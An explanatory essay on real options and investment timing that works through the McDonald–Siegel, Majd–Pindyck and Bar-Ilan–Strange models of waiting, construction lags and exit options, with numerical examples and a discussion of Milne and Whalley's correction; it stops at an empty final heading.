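# Time-to-build lags and the value of waiting to invest

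## Why waiting has value, and what changes when building takes years

Real options theory is the branch of investment economics about when to commit money that cannot be recovered. The name comes from finance, where a call option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. A firm that owns a patent, a plot of land or an oil lease has a similar right to pay for a project now or later and get a working project in return. Investing uses up that right, so a project whose expected benefits only just cover its costs is usually not yet worth starting.

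Much of the early theory assumed that a project is ready to use as soon as the investor pays for it. Real projects have a building lag, the time from the decision to start until the project is usable. Majd and Pindyck (1985), in *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions*, put it at eight to ten years for a new line of aircraft and at least five or six for an underground mine. Public bodies, including those meant to reduce risks from advanced AI, also have building lags, since they must find and train people before they can start work. A long lag makes waiting riskier, because an investor who waits until the need is clear will have nothing ready for years. It also makes starting riskier, because conditions may be very different by the time the project is finished. The easiest way to see which effect is larger is to begin with a project that has no lag.

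Waiting has value when the payoff is uncertain, the investor cannot recover the money, and the investor is free to choose the date. Décamps, Mariotti and Villeneuve (2003), in *Irreversible Investment in Alternative Projects*, trace this framing to two 1974 papers, one by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher and the other by Claude Henry.

### A factory that gains from a year's delay

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A firm can build a widget factory instantly for $800. The factory makes one widget a year forever, at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. The interest rate is 10 percent.

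If the firm builds the factory today, it earns $100 at once and an expected $100 in every later year, for a present value of $1,100. Subtracting the $800 cost leaves a net present value of $300, so the textbook rule is to build. If the firm instead waits a year and builds only if the price has gone up, it has a 50% chance of spending $800 on a factory then worth $1,650, and otherwise spends nothing. That plan is worth $386 today. The value of waiting is the value of the right to invest later minus the value of investing now, which is $86 here.

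The $86 is the expected loss the firm avoids by waiting, minus what the delay costs it. Delay costs the firm its first $100 widget but keeps $800 in the bank for a year, which is worth $73 in today's money, so the firm loses $27. If the price falls to $50, the factory will be worth only $550 next year, $250 less than it costs to build, and a firm that has waited avoids that loss. The chance of this is one half, so avoiding the loss is worth half of $250, discounted for a year, or $114. Subtracting the $27 gives $86, allowing for rounding.

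The good price does not affect how much more waiting is worth than investing today, because a firm that has already built also benefits from it. If the good price rises from $150 to $200, investing today is worth $550 and waiting is worth $636, so the gap is still $86. If the bad price falls from $50 to $25, the gap grows to $211. Bernanke (1980) proved a general version in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*. An investor should commit only when the cost of delay exceeds the probability that next period's news will show the commitment to be a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of the mistake. Maoz calls this the "Bad News Principle".

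A firm that must build now or never has no later choice to protect, so it should take the $300. A firm that can wait should build at once only if the factory costs less than $642. The same result can be expressed as a price, with the cost held at $800 and next year's price either 50 percent higher or 50 percent lower than today's. The net-present-value threshold, at which expected discounted benefits just cover discounted costs, is then $73 a widget. The investment threshold, the lowest price at which it is best to start at once, is $125. The waiting premium is the percentage by which the investment threshold exceeds the net-present-value threshold, here 71 percent.

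### The McDonald–Siegel model

A price that changes once and then stays fixed is convenient but not very realistic. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel (1982) let the project's value keep changing indefinitely. They began with a public project, a canal through Everglades National Park, and pointed out that building it now and building it later are mutually exclusive. A positive net present value does not justify choosing one if the other is worth more.

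In the basic model, the investor can at any time pay a fixed, sunk cost K and receive a finished project worth V. The investor always knows today's V, and its future path follows geometric Brownian motion. This means that in each short interval V changes by a random percentage whose average and typical size stay constant and which doesn't depend on earlier changes. A 10 percent rise is as likely for a project worth $1 million as for one worth $100 million, V can never fall below zero, and forecasts become less certain further into the future. The results depend mainly on two numbers. Volatility, σ, is the typical size of the random yearly changes. The cost of delay, δ, is the yearly return, as a share of project value, that an owner of the finished project gets and a waiting investor forgoes.

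The best policy is to choose a cutoff C and invest the first time V reaches it. The profit on that day will be C − K, but the day may be far off and may never come. McDonald and Siegel showed that a dollar payable on that day is worth (V/C)^β today, where β is the positive root of

½σ²β(β − 1) + (r − δ)β − r = 0

and r is the riskless interest rate. The right to invest is thus worth (C − K)(V/C)^β. A higher cutoff makes the first factor larger and the second smaller. The two balance at

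V* = [β/(β − 1)]K

which is the investment threshold. Since β is greater than 1, V* is always above K.

For a project that costs $6 million, with σ = 0.20, r = 0.02 and δ = 0.06, the equation for β reduces to β² − 3β − 1 = 0, so β is about 3.30 and β/(β − 1) about 1.43. The investor should wait until the project is worth about $8.6 million, a waiting premium of 43 percent. Uncertainty accounts for all of this premium, because the threshold falls back to $6 million as σ shrinks towards zero with r and δ at these values. The next table changes σ and δ one at a time.

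| σ | δ | β | Investment threshold V* | Waiting premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.06 | 9.42 | $6.7 million | 12% |
| 0.20 | 0.06 | 3.30 | $8.6 million | 43% |
| 0.40 | 0.06 | 1.65 | $15.2 million | 154% |
| 0.20 | 0.02 | 1.62 | $15.7 million | 162% |
| 0.20 | 0.12 | 6.16 | $7.2 million | 19% |

Even when the premium is large, investing too early may lose little money. With the original numbers, the value of waiting is about $790,000 when V is $6 million and the project would only break even. It falls to roughly $48,000 when V is $8 million and to zero at $8.6 million, so an investor who breaks the rule by investing at $8 million loses only about $48,000.

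Firms invest only because delay has a cost, δ. If δ were zero, the project's whole return would come as growth in V. Whoever holds the right to invest already benefits from that growth while keeping K in the bank, so they would never have a reason to invest. Pindyck compares this position to owning an option to buy an apartment building. The holder gains when the building appreciates but collects no rent, so a higher rent is a stronger reason to buy. In the widget example, the forgone $100 corresponds to the rent. If δ is very large, the choice becomes now or never, and the ordinary net-present-value rule applies again. The cost of delay can also represent profits that competitors will erode as they enter.

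McDonald and Siegel drew a rule of thumb from the formula, and this rule did much to make the formula famous. If investors are neutral towards risk, V has no tendency to grow or shrink, and its variance σ² equals the interest rate, then β is 2 and the investor should wait until benefits are twice the cost. At an interest rate of 2 percent, this requires a σ of only about 0.14, less than the stock market's usual 0.20. Even for a project expected to lose a quarter of its value every year, they found cases in which the investor should wait for a premium of up to 20 percent.

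These figures depend on the discount rate. The riskless rate is the right one to use if some traded asset, or mix of assets, tracks V. That assumption is reasonable for a copper mine but not for a canal through a park. Where it fails, the analyst can still solve the model with a chosen rate, but Pindyck notes that no theory supplies the right one without further assumptions about preferences.

### A value that fluctuates and a fact that waiting reveals

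In McDonald and Siegel's model, waiting never ends the investor's uncertainty. Next year the investor will know that year's V, but the following year will be just as uncertain then as next year is now. The investor waits until V is high enough to leave room for a later fall.

Arrow, Fisher and Henry considered a different kind of ignorance, one that waiting can remove. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its manual on cost-benefit analysis, illustrates it with a forest that could be cleared for farmland. Clearing is irreversible, and nobody yet knows what the forest is worth. In the chapter's figures, keeping the forest for good yields 320 if it turns out to hold valuable genetic information and 60 if it does not. Keeping it for now and clearing it later yields 140 in either case. A decision-maker who waits to find out can choose the 320 or the 140 accordingly, which at even odds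 is worth 230 on average. Committing today to keeping the forest for good is worth 190. Quasi-option value is the value that such information adds.

Alex Cukierman and Bernanke both applied this kind of learning to business investment in 1980. Bernanke pictured the investor's beliefs as an urn of black and white marbles, in which the share of white ones is the estimated chance of a good result. Each observation adds one marble. When the urn holds few marbles, a new one shifts the estimate a lot, so the investor holds back. The investor commits more as marbles accumulate and each new one matters less. In another of Bernanke's examples, an energy-importing country faces a new cartel, and firms don't know whether it will last. They must choose between energy-using and energy-saving equipment, and investment can collapse while they wait to find out, even though either kind of equipment looks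 better than leaving resources idle.

Economists have since disagreed about how quasi-option value relates to the value of waiting. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, held that the Arrow–Fisher–Henry concept was distinct from Bernanke's. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) illustrates the difference with the widget factory at twice the scale. Building now is worth $600. Building a year later, whatever the price, is worth $545. Waiting a year and then building only if the price is high is worth $773. Quasi-option value is the difference between the last two, $227 when calculated from unrounded figures, and measures what information adds if the delay will happen anyway. The value of waiting is $773 minus $600, or $173, because it also counts the cost of the delay. The terminology is not settled, though.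 The OECD chapter prefers to define quasi-option value as the gain over the better of the two immediate commitments, which here would be the $173.

Confusing a value that fluctuates with a fact that is unknown can lead to bad advice. In the McDonald–Siegel model, uncertainty that never shrinks produces a 43 percent premium, while Bernanke wrote that uncertainty which is unlikely to shrink soon has no effect on the decision. Both are right, because they describe different kinds of uncertainty. When V fluctuates, the investor gets news every day, and some of it may be bad enough to call the project off, but waiting may bring no news about an unknown fact. A company that doesn't know how much oil lies under its land, and can find out only by drilling, learns nothing by waiting. It would be a mistake to represent that ignorance with a large σ and conclude that the company should wait.

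Waiting can also do irreversible harm. Money spent on cutting emissions cannot be recovered, which is a reason to let climate science advance first, but warming accumulates in the meantime and cannot readily be undone either. The OECD chapter includes both irreversibilities in the same decision tree.

### Adding the building lag

If the earlier $800 widget factory takes a year to build, with the whole cost due at the start and no way to stop construction, building now is worth $200, because the first widget arrives a year later. Waiting to see the price is worth $318.

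Whether the lag strengthens the case for waiting depends on the measure. The lag raises the investment threshold from $125 a widget to $137. It also raises the net-present-value threshold, from $73 to $80. The waiting premium, which is the gap between the two thresholds, stays at 71 percent because the lag shrinks the payoff in the same proportion whenever the firm starts. At today's price of $100, the value of waiting in money rises from $86 to $118, although the right to invest is worth less than before. That increase depends on comparing the two factories at the same price. At $110 a widget, the slow factory has a net present value of $300, the same as the instant factory at $100, and its value of waiting is again $86.

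The cost of delay works the same way when V moves continuously. An investor who starts building forgoes the return δ until the project is finished. With δ at 0.06, a project that would be worth $10 million if it were already complete is worth only about $7 million today if it takes six years to build. Majd and Pindyck therefore reported each cutoff both as a plain project value and after subtracting the income forgone during construction. A longer construction period can raise the plain figure substantially when δ is large, but it has little effect on the adjusted one.

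With a construction lag, the value of waiting also depends on how high the good price is. When the factory could be built instantly, raising the good price left the value of waiting at $86. When the factory takes time to build, raising the good price from $150 to $200 cuts the value of waiting from $118 to $95. A firm that started today would be selling widgets next year, while a firm that waited would still be building, so waiting loses more revenue when the price turns out to be higher.

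The size of this effect depends on what the investor can do after starting. Some builders have a suspension option, the right to halt work partway and resume it later; Majd and Pindyck solved that case. Others face committed construction, which they must finish and pay for once it has begun. The difference matters a great deal if important news will arrive during construction. Suppose a plant takes five years to build, and a court will rule in three years on whether it may operate. A firm that starts today will learn the ruling when the work is more than half done, and can act on it only if it is able to stop building.

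The owner may also have an exit option, the right to shut the finished project down. Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange studied lags with this option, which limits the loss from a bad outcome but does not change the profit forgone by missing a good one.

Spreading payments over time also lowers a project's cost in present value. At 2 percent interest, $6 million paid evenly over six years has a present value of $5.65 million, compared with $6 million if paid at the start. This lower cost reduces the net-present-value threshold, so a comparison between a fast project and a slow one can confuse the effect of the lag with the effect of paying later.

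Finally, the investor may not know how long the work will take. Pindyck's later paper, *Investments of Uncertain Cost* (1993), separates uncertainty about outside prices from technical uncertainty, which concerns the time, effort and materials a project will need. Technical uncertainty falls only as the work proceeds, so waiting does not reduce it. When building is the only way to learn, it can be worth starting a project with a negative net present value, provided the builder can stop if the early stages go badly.

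## Finding the threshold when construction can or cannot be halted

The best-known model of investment with a building lag is Majd and Pindyck's. It allows the builder to suspend construction, but most of the thresholds they published actually describe a builder who has to finish. The difference matters because a lag changes the waiting premium only if the builder can stop.

### Majd and Pindyck's model

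K is the outlay still needed to finish a project. The builder can spend at most k a year, so at the start the shortest possible building lag is K/k years. The project earns nothing until K reaches zero, when the builder receives a finished project worth V. During construction, V follows the same random process as in McDonald and Siegel's model. The builder learns nothing from construction about where V will go next, and V already includes the value of any exit option on the finished project. The builder can halt and resume at no cost but cannot recover money already spent.

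When construction can be halted, it is a chain of options. *Numerical Methods for Contingent Claims Analysis of Investment Decisions* (Meehan 1988), a thesis supervised by Pindyck, describes a project that is $10 million from completion and can absorb up to $1 million per period. Spending the first million buys the right to spend the next one on a project that is $9 million from completion. A builder who spends nothing keeps the same choice for the following period. Meehan's builder might be halfway through a widget factory when the price of widgets drops to a tenth of what they cost to make. Abandoning the factory may then be sensible.

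The cost of construction is proportional to the amount spent, so if one dollar is worth spending this month, so is every dollar up to the limit. The builder therefore spends at rate k or not at all. The remaining task is to find a cutoff V*(K) for each value of K. The builder works when V is above the cutoff and waits when it is below.

Let F(V, K) be the value of the right to complete the project. While the builder is working, F satisfies

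½σ²V²F_VV + (r − δ)VF_V − rF − k(F_K + 1) = 0

where the subscripts denote rates of change. The first three terms are the ones that apply to any investor holding a right whose value depends on V. The last term is for construction. Spending k a year reduces the remaining cost, which raises F, and it also uses up k dollars. While the builder waits, that term disappears, and F is a constant times V^β, with the same β as in the McDonald–Siegel formula.

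Majd and Pindyck imposed five boundary conditions to select the right solution from the many that satisfy the equation. The right to build is worth V when no cost remains and nothing when V is zero. When V is very large, the builder will almost certainly finish without a pause, so an extra dollar of V adds e^(−δK/k) dollars to F. At the cutoff, the value of working must equal the value of waiting, and the two values must have the same slope with respect to V. No formula satisfies the equation and all five conditions, so they solved the model numerically, working backwards from completion in steps of three months' spending.

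Majd and Pindyck's main example is the earlier $6 million project, with σ = 0.20, δ = 0.06 and r = 0.02, but with spending limited to $1 million a year. With no lag, the builder should start when V, the value of a finished project, reaches $8.6 million. They reported that the lag raises this threshold to $11.02 million. The threshold falls as the work advances, because money already spent no longer counts. It is $7.03 million with $4 million left to spend and $3.32 million with $2 million left. If V drops below the current threshold, work stops until V recovers.

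The reported cutoff is about twice the $5.65 million present value of the outlays. Majd and Pindyck concluded that a simple net-present-value rule could lead to "gross over-investment". They also concluded that uncertainty depresses investment more when outlays are flexible, which makes spending more sensitive to risk than in traditional models.

### Committed construction

If the builder cannot halt construction, the model has an exact solution. Milne and Whalley (1996) derived it in *New Analysis of a Model of Time to Build*, and the derivation needs little beyond the McDonald–Siegel argument.

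A builder who starts today will pay k a year for K/k years, which costs (k/r)(1 − e^(−rK/k)) in present value. In return the builder gets a finished project K/k years from now, worth Ve^(−δK/k) today after subtracting the forgone income. Setting the two equal gives the net-present-value threshold:

V_NPV = (k/r)[e^(δK/k) − e^((δ−r)K/k)]

Choosing when to start involves the same trade-off as with no lag. The lag multiplies the payoff by one constant and changes the cost to another, and neither constant affects β. The best cutoff is therefore

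V^c = [β/(β − 1)] V_NPV = [β/(β − 1)](k/r)[e^(δK/k) − e^((δ−r)K/k)]

As with the widget factory, the lag in the six-year project raises both thresholds in the same proportion. The net-present-value threshold, V_NPV, rises from $6 million to about $8.10 million, and the investment threshold, V^c, rises from $8.6 million to about $11.6 million. The waiting premium stays at 43 percent, as it would for a one-year or twenty-year build if σ, δ and r didn't change.

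Thus a lag alone barely changes the case for waiting in this model. At the net-present-value threshold, where committing would only break even, the value of waiting is about $750,000, compared with $790,000 without a lag. People who argue that a long lag is a reason to ignore option value and start early need a further assumption, such as the ability to halt construction.

The formula also explains the gap between $11.02 million and $5.65 million. Even without uncertainty, forgone income raises the threshold from $5.65 million to $8.10 million. The option to wait then raises it to $11.6 million. Each step happens to be an increase of about 43 percent.

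When construction cannot be halted, the lag magnifies the effect of uncertainty on the investment threshold in dollars but not in percentage terms. Raising σ from 0.10 to 0.20 adds $1.9 million to the threshold with no lag and $2.6 million with a six-year lag, an increase of 28 percent in both cases.

The table below compares the threshold for committed construction with the cutoffs Majd and Pindyck reported for starting the same six-year project. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

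| σ | δ | Net-present-value threshold | Committed-construction threshold | Waiting premium | Cutoff reported by Majd and Pindyck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.02 | 6.4 | 10.5 | 64% | 11.02 |
| 0.10 | 0.06 | 8.1 | 9.1 | 12% | 9.03 |
| 0.10 | 0.12 | 11.6 | 12.2 | 5% | 12.43 |
| 0.20 | 0.02 | 6.4 | 16.7 | 162% | 20.09 |
| 0.20 | 0.06 | 8.1 | 11.6 | 43% | 11.02 |
| 0.20 | 0.12 | 11.6 | 13.9 | 19% | 12.81 |
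| 0.40 | 0.02 | 6.4 | 37.2 | 483% | 121.51 |
| 0.40 | 0.06 | 8.1 | 20.5 | 154% | 24.53 |
| 0.40 | 0.12 | 11.6 | 20.2 | 74% | 20.09 |

With σ at 0.20, the committed threshold falls from $16.7 million to $11.6 million as δ rises from 0.02 to 0.06, then increases to $13.9 million at 0.12. As Majd and Pindyck correctly explained, a higher cost of delay lowers the premium, but it also raises the net-present-value threshold when there is a lag, and over six years this second effect eventually dominates.

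### The missing condition

The last two threshold columns should differ, because one is for a builder who has to finish and the other is for a builder who can stop. But in six of the nine rows they are within 8 percent of each other, about as close as Majd and Pindyck's method allows, since the values of V in their main table are about 16 percent apart. In the other three rows, where volatility is high or the cost of delay is low, the reported cutoffs are too high even for a builder who has to finish, one of them by a factor of more than three.

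Milne and Whalley traced the problem to a missing boundary condition. The model needs six and Majd and Pindyck supplied five. The committed solution satisfies all five, which shows that they cannot be enough to describe a builder with a suspension option. The sixth is

F_K = −1 at V = V*(K)

When V is at the cutoff, a dollar of construction spending must add exactly one dollar to the value of the project. If it added more, the builder should already have been working at a slightly lower V, and if it added less, the builder should have stopped sooner. The five original conditions make the values of working and waiting meet smoothly at the cutoff, but they don't determine whether the next dollar is worth spending.

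Majd and Pindyck's results fail this check. At their cutoff of $11.02 million, the right to complete the project is worth $2.02 million with $6 million left to spend and $3.34 million with $5 million left, so spending the next $1 million adds $1.32 million of value. A builder who could stop afterwards should not hesitate to spend it, so the true cutoff must be lower.

The same is true at the committed threshold of $11.6 million, where the next dollar adds about $1.37. That is not a mistake for a builder who has to finish, because the builder cannot buy only the next dollar's worth of construction and must choose between the whole six-year program and waiting.

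The omission is understandable because Majd and Pindyck adapted a standard method for valuing an American put, an option to sell a share at a fixed price at any time before it expires. The holder of a put has one decision to make and knows exactly what exercising it will pay, so the method can calculate the value of continuing first and then find the cutoff. A builder who can suspend work has a second decision to make, and the value of continuing depends on the later cutoffs, so the value and the cutoff must be calculated together.

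Other numbers in the working paper support the same conclusion. Being able to stop cannot make the right to build less valuable, yet when V is $42.52 million, Majd and Pindyck value that right at $23.70 million, while committing to the whole program is worth $24.01 million. They also calculated that doubling the maximum rate of spending from $0.5 million to $1 million a year, which cuts the lag from 12 years to six, adds $0.98 million to the value of the right when V is $10 million and $2.76 million when V is $15 million. The formula for committed construction gives $0.97 million and $2.83 million. These figures remain useful estimates of what faster construction is worth to a builder who has to finish.

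All the cutoffs quoted here come from the 1985 working paper. Majd and Pindyck published the article in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in March 1987, and Milne and Whalley describe the same faults in that version's tables. Their correction, *'Time to build, option value and investment decisions': a comment*, appeared in the same journal in 2000. It confirms that the original analysis left out an essential condition. It also reverses the conclusion about risk, finding that long building times reduce the effect of volatility on the investment threshold when the builder can halt construction.

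Some later work still does not use the correction. Kauppinen, Salo and Siddiqui (2016), in *The Impact of Uncertain Revenues and Costs on Time-to-Build Projects*, extended the model to a project whose revenues and running costs are both unpredictable. Like Majd and Pindyck, they required the values of working and waiting to meet smoothly at the threshold, but they omitted the condition on the next dollar of spending. They also calculated the thresholds for every stage before filling in the values for a builder who is waiting, so the benefit of future pauses could not affect the decision to start. Their finding that greater volatility always raises the threshold is plausible, but they probably overstate the increase for a builder who can stop.

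### What the right to stop changes

An option to suspend construction reduces the value of waiting, and the widget factory shows why. Suppose the factory takes a year to build, and $100 of its $800 cost is due at the start and $700 on completion, when the builder will know whether the price of a widget has moved to $150 or $50. If the price is $50, a builder who can abandon the project will do so rather than pay $700 for a factory worth $550.

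Starting today is worth $264 if the builder has to finish and $332 if the builder can stop. Waiting a year and building only if the price is high is worth $347 in both cases. The right to stop therefore reduces the gain from waiting from $83 to $15. A builder who can stop risks only $100 before the news arrives, so waiting avoids a much smaller loss. If the builder had to pay most of the $800 at the start, the right to stop would be worth nothing, because finishing would be worth more than the remaining cost even at the low price.

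Milne and Whalley proved that in the full model, too, the threshold with a suspension option is always below the threshold for committed construction. They then recalculated the threshold with a suspension option by working backward from completion, finding the value and the cutoff together at each stage. For a project with σ = 0.50, δ = 0.12 and r = 0.04, committed construction has a waiting premium of 123 percent, however long it takes. With a suspension option, the premium is about 60 percent for a three-year build and under 10 percent for a 12-year build. These percentages come from their 1996 working paper. Both it and the published comment conclude that the ordinary net-present-value rule can sometimes be a reasonable initial guide.

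The contrast is especially large when volatility is high. In Majd and Pindyck's six-year example, where σ is only 0.20, Milne and Whalley's method gives a threshold between $10 million and $11 million, a premium of around 30 percent instead of 43 percent. The right to stop construction is valuable here, but there is still a strong reason to wait.

The premium can fall even when the threshold rises. Milne and Whalley plotted both against building time for a project with σ = 0.40, δ = 0.05 and r = 0.02. With committed construction, the threshold rises steadily from 2.9 times the project's cost if building is instant to 4.6 times if it takes 12 years. With a suspension option, the threshold falls and then rises as building time increases. It falls at first because the growing value of being able to stop outweighs the income forgone during construction, and rises over longer lags because the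 forgone income has the stronger effect. The premium shrinks throughout because the net-present-value threshold rises faster than the investment threshold.

Milne and Whalley wrote that the initial fall always happens, whatever the parameters. They based this on an approximate expansion, and it appears to be too strong. Expanding the model's equations for a short lag gives

V*/K ≈ [β/(β − 1)][1 + (δ − r/2 − σ²/2)K/k]

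The committed threshold has the same expansion without the σ²/2. Each year of construction that the builder can interrupt therefore lowers the ratio of the two thresholds by about σ²/2, at least at first. The threshold for interruptible construction itself falls only if σ² is greater than 2δ − r. The project Milne and Whalley plotted meets this condition (0.16 > 0.08). Majd and Pindyck's does not (0.04 < 0.10), and its threshold rises from $8.6 million without a lag to more than $10 million with one. The expansion also fits another of Milne and Whalley's results, that changing δ leaves the ratio almost unchanged.

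Their account of very long builds needs a similar qualification. In every case they computed, the threshold with a suspension option lay between the net-present-value threshold and the committed one, and they concluded that the premium tends to zero as building time grows. Those were numerical results for builds of up to 12 years. For an endless build the model has an exact solution, because the time remaining no longer matters and the only variable left is V after subtracting the income forgone during construction. The ratio of the investment threshold to the net-present-value threshold then approaches

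r/δ + [2r/(2r + σ²)][1 − (r/δ)(β − 1)/β]

With Majd and Pindyck's σ, δ and r, this is about 0.72. The builder should start while V is still 28 percent below the net-present-value threshold, so the waiting premium is negative. The net-present-value threshold assumes the builder will pay the entire cost of construction, but a builder who can stop will pay the later bills only if the project still looks good. When most of the bills are far in the future, starting is a cheap way to keep the project available.

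An endless build is a limiting case, and a six-year project with a volatility of 0.20 is far from it. The 12-year project with a volatility of 0.50 may be fairly close to the point where the premium disappears. A long lag can remove the case for waiting, but only if construction can actually be halted and either volatility or the cost of delay is high.

Builders are often less able to halt construction than the Majd–Pindyck model assumes. Majd and Pindyck acknowledged that a halted project may rust and that keeping workers and equipment available costs money, but they left out these costs for simplicity. Including them would make the builder less willing to pause and would move the threshold back towards the one for committed construction. Kauppinen and colleagues give the example of a coal-fired power plant, where the decision to build is practically irreversible, and advise against using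 the Majd–Pindyck model for such a project.

Some builders can abandon a project during the delay but cannot pause and resume it. *Investment under uncertainty with implementation delay* gives formulas for the value of this right when there is a gap between deciding to invest and carrying out the decision, covering several degrees of freedom to abandon. Projects therefore range from those the builder can suspend to those the builder is committed to finishing. A project's place in that range depends on how much the builder still has to pay when bad news arrives and how much of that the builder can avoid.

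### Growth during construction and the timing of payments

In Majd and Pindyck's main example, the return on a finished project comes as income rather than growth. V tends to shrink by 4 percent a year after the adjustment for risk, because r is 0.02 and δ is 0.06. If V tends to grow instead, the project may be worth considerably more by the time it is ready, so a builder can start at a lower V.

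*The Impact of Operational Delay on Irreversible Investment under Knightian Uncertainty* (Delaney, 2022) gives a simple formula for this effect. The investor decides today, and both the payment and the payoff come at the end of the lag. If V grows at an average rate μ, the investment threshold is the threshold without a lag multiplied by e^(−μ × lag). Delaney's example is a project that costs 100, with a discount rate of 20 percent, growth of 10 percent and volatility of 20 percent. With these numbers, the threshold is about 235 with no lag and 192 with a two-year lag.

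The net-present-value threshold also falls in the same proportion, from 100 to 82, so the waiting premium stays at 135 percent. As Delaney notes, the length of the delay does not affect the value of waiting in this setting. The investor starts at a lower V because V will probably be higher by the time the payoff arrives.

Delaney mainly studies an investor facing Knightian uncertainty, who does not trust any single estimate of the probabilities and plans for the worst of a range of them. Such an investor uses a pessimistic growth rate, μ − σκ, where κ measures the degree of distrust. If κ is high enough to make this rate negative, a lag raises the threshold instead of lowering it. With the figures above, this happens when κ exceeds 0.5. Without a lag, more distrust makes the investor act sooner, because investing turns an uncertain prospect into a known payment. A lag removes that advantage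 because the investor remains exposed to the uncertainty until the project is ready.

The threshold also depends on when the builder pays. In Majd and Pindyck's example, the threshold for committed construction is $12.3 million if the builder pays all $6 million at the start, $11.6 million if the payments are spread evenly over six years, and $10.9 million if everything is due at the end. The premium is 43 percent in all three cases. With spread payments, the threshold can fall below its no-lag level if growth is fast enough. At r = 0.06 and δ = 0.02, with volatility still at 0.20, the threshold is $25.8 million for an instant project and $24.4 million for one that takes six years.

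In *Implementation lag and the investment decision*, Sarkar and Zhang (2013) showed more generally that the usual findings, that a longer lag and greater uncertainty both raise the investment threshold, can be overturned if the project grows fast enough or if the investor can reverse enough of the investment. In *Investment policy with time-to-build* (2015), they showed that a lag can affect a company with debt quite differently from one without it. For a company that has chosen its best level of debt, the effect depends crucially on the share of the cost due at the start.

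Expected changes in running costs can have a similar effect to growth in revenue. Kauppinen and colleagues considered a project that takes at least 12 years to build, with running costs falling by 20 percent a year. In some cases it was best to start while running costs still exceeded revenue, because the project would probably be profitable by the time it was finished. Their cutoffs have the weakness described earlier, but this result does not depend on it, since the project would start even sooner under the ordinary net-present-value rule.

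In all of these models the investor knows the minimum building time, and market conditions do not change it. In *The impact of delivery lags on irreversible investment under uncertainty*, Alvarez and Keppo (2002) let the lag depend on revenue, to represent bottlenecks among suppliers of investment goods. The waiting premium stayed constant for committed construction because the lag shrank every payoff in the same proportion, which is no longer true when the lag varies with revenue. They found that a revenue-dependent lag can greatly slow investment, and that waiting can be worth more than investing even when a project would otherwise look highly profitable.

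## Finding the threshold when the finished project can be shut down

A builder who has to finish a project may still have the option to shut it down afterward, which ends the running costs if the price is too low. In *Investment Lags* (*American Economic Review*, June 1996), Bar-Ilan and Strange combined this option with a building lag and concluded that more uncertainty can make a firm start sooner. Their reasoning is sound, but a mistake in the calculations made the effect look much stronger than it is.

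### How volatility can make waiting more expensive

Suppose a widget factory takes a year to build and costs $30, which the firm must pay when the factory opens. Making a widget costs $100. Widgets also sell for $100 today, so the factory would earn nothing at today's price. Next year the price will rise or fall by $20, with equal probability, and then stay there. The interest rate is 10 percent.

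If the firm starts today and the price rises, the factory will earn $20 a year from the day it opens, which makes it worth $220. If the price falls, the firm will pay the $30 it owes and close the factory at once. On average the firm gets $110 and pays $30, and the difference is worth $73 today. If the firm instead waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, it avoids paying for a factory it would close, but the factory opens a year later. Waiting is worth $79 today, so the firm should wait.

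Now suppose the price will move by $50 instead of $20. Starting today is worth $223 and waiting is worth $215, so the firm should start at once. The greater uncertainty has removed the reason to wait.

Waiting saves the firm $15 in both cases, because it avoids paying for the factory if the price falls and pays for it later if the price rises. But if the price rises, waiting also costs the firm a year's profit. Allowing for the 50 percent chance of a rise, that profit is worth $9 today with the $20 swing and $23 with the $50 swing. The size of a price fall doesn't affect the comparison, because the firm would close the factory whether the price fell to $80 or $50.

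The next table shows that this result requires both the lag and the exit option. With no lag, the firm pays the $30 as soon as it decides to build.

| Factory | Value of waiting, $20 swing | Value of waiting, $50 swing |
|---|---|---|
| No lag, can close | $16 | $16 |
| One-year lag, can close | $6 | $0 |
| One-year lag, cannot close | $106 | $242 |

With no lag, Bernanke's bad-news argument holds and the size of the good news doesn't matter. If the price falls, a firm that cannot close bears the whole loss, and a wider price swing makes that loss larger. Volatility adds to the cost of waiting, without also adding to the loss that waiting avoids, only if the firm has both a lag and an exit option.

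### Bar-Ilan and Strange's model

In the 1996 model, the firm can enter and leave the market as often as it likes. It begins idle and watches the price P, which follows geometric Brownian motion with average growth μ and volatility σ. When it decides to enter, it commits itself to paying an entry cost K when the plant is ready h years later. Until then, it earns nothing and pays no running costs. Once the plant is ready, the firm can make one unit a year at a running cost of c, and it can close at any time by paying an exit cost E. To come back, it must wait another h years and pay K again.

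Al-Foraih, Johnson and Duck (2014), in *Investment Lags: A Numerical Approach*, set the problem out in terms of what the firm is worth when it is idle, when it is operating and when it is building. An idle firm is worth

V₀(P) = bP^β

which has the same form as the right to invest in the McDonald–Siegel model. An operating firm is worth

V₁(P) = P/(r − μ) − c/r + aP^(−α)

where r is the discount rate. The first two terms are the value of producing forever. The last is the value of being able to close, which grows as the price falls. The exponents β and −α are the positive and negative roots of ½σ²x(x − 1) + μx − r = 0, while a and b are constants still to be found.

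A firm that starts building today will have a finished plant in h years. If the price is then above the exit price, P_L, the firm will be worth V₁. If the price is lower, the firm will close the plant immediately and be worth V₀ − E. The firm's value today, V₂, is the probability-weighted average of these outcomes over all possible prices at completion, discounted at r. V₂ excludes the entry cost, which the firm is committed to paying and which has a present value of Ke^(−rh).

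Four conditions jointly determine a, b, the exit price and the investment threshold. At the exit price, operating must be worth as much as closing, and the two values must have the same slope. At the investment threshold, being idle must be worth as much as V₂ − Ke^(−rh), again with equal slopes. The firm can't choose its investment threshold separately from its exit price, because the value of entering depends on when it will later close, and the value of closing depends on how easily it can return.

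In this model the firm should never abandon the project during the lag, however low the price falls. It pays no running costs before the plant is ready and owes K whether or not it abandons the project, so leaving early saves nothing. If there is an exit cost, leaving early only means paying it sooner. By waiting until completion, the firm can still benefit if the price recovers. Leaving early could be worthwhile if cancelling allowed the firm to avoid K. The firm would then have something like the suspension option, which is valuable because it saves construction spending. The exit option in Bar-Ilan and Strange's model saves only running costs.

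### The published numbers and the correction

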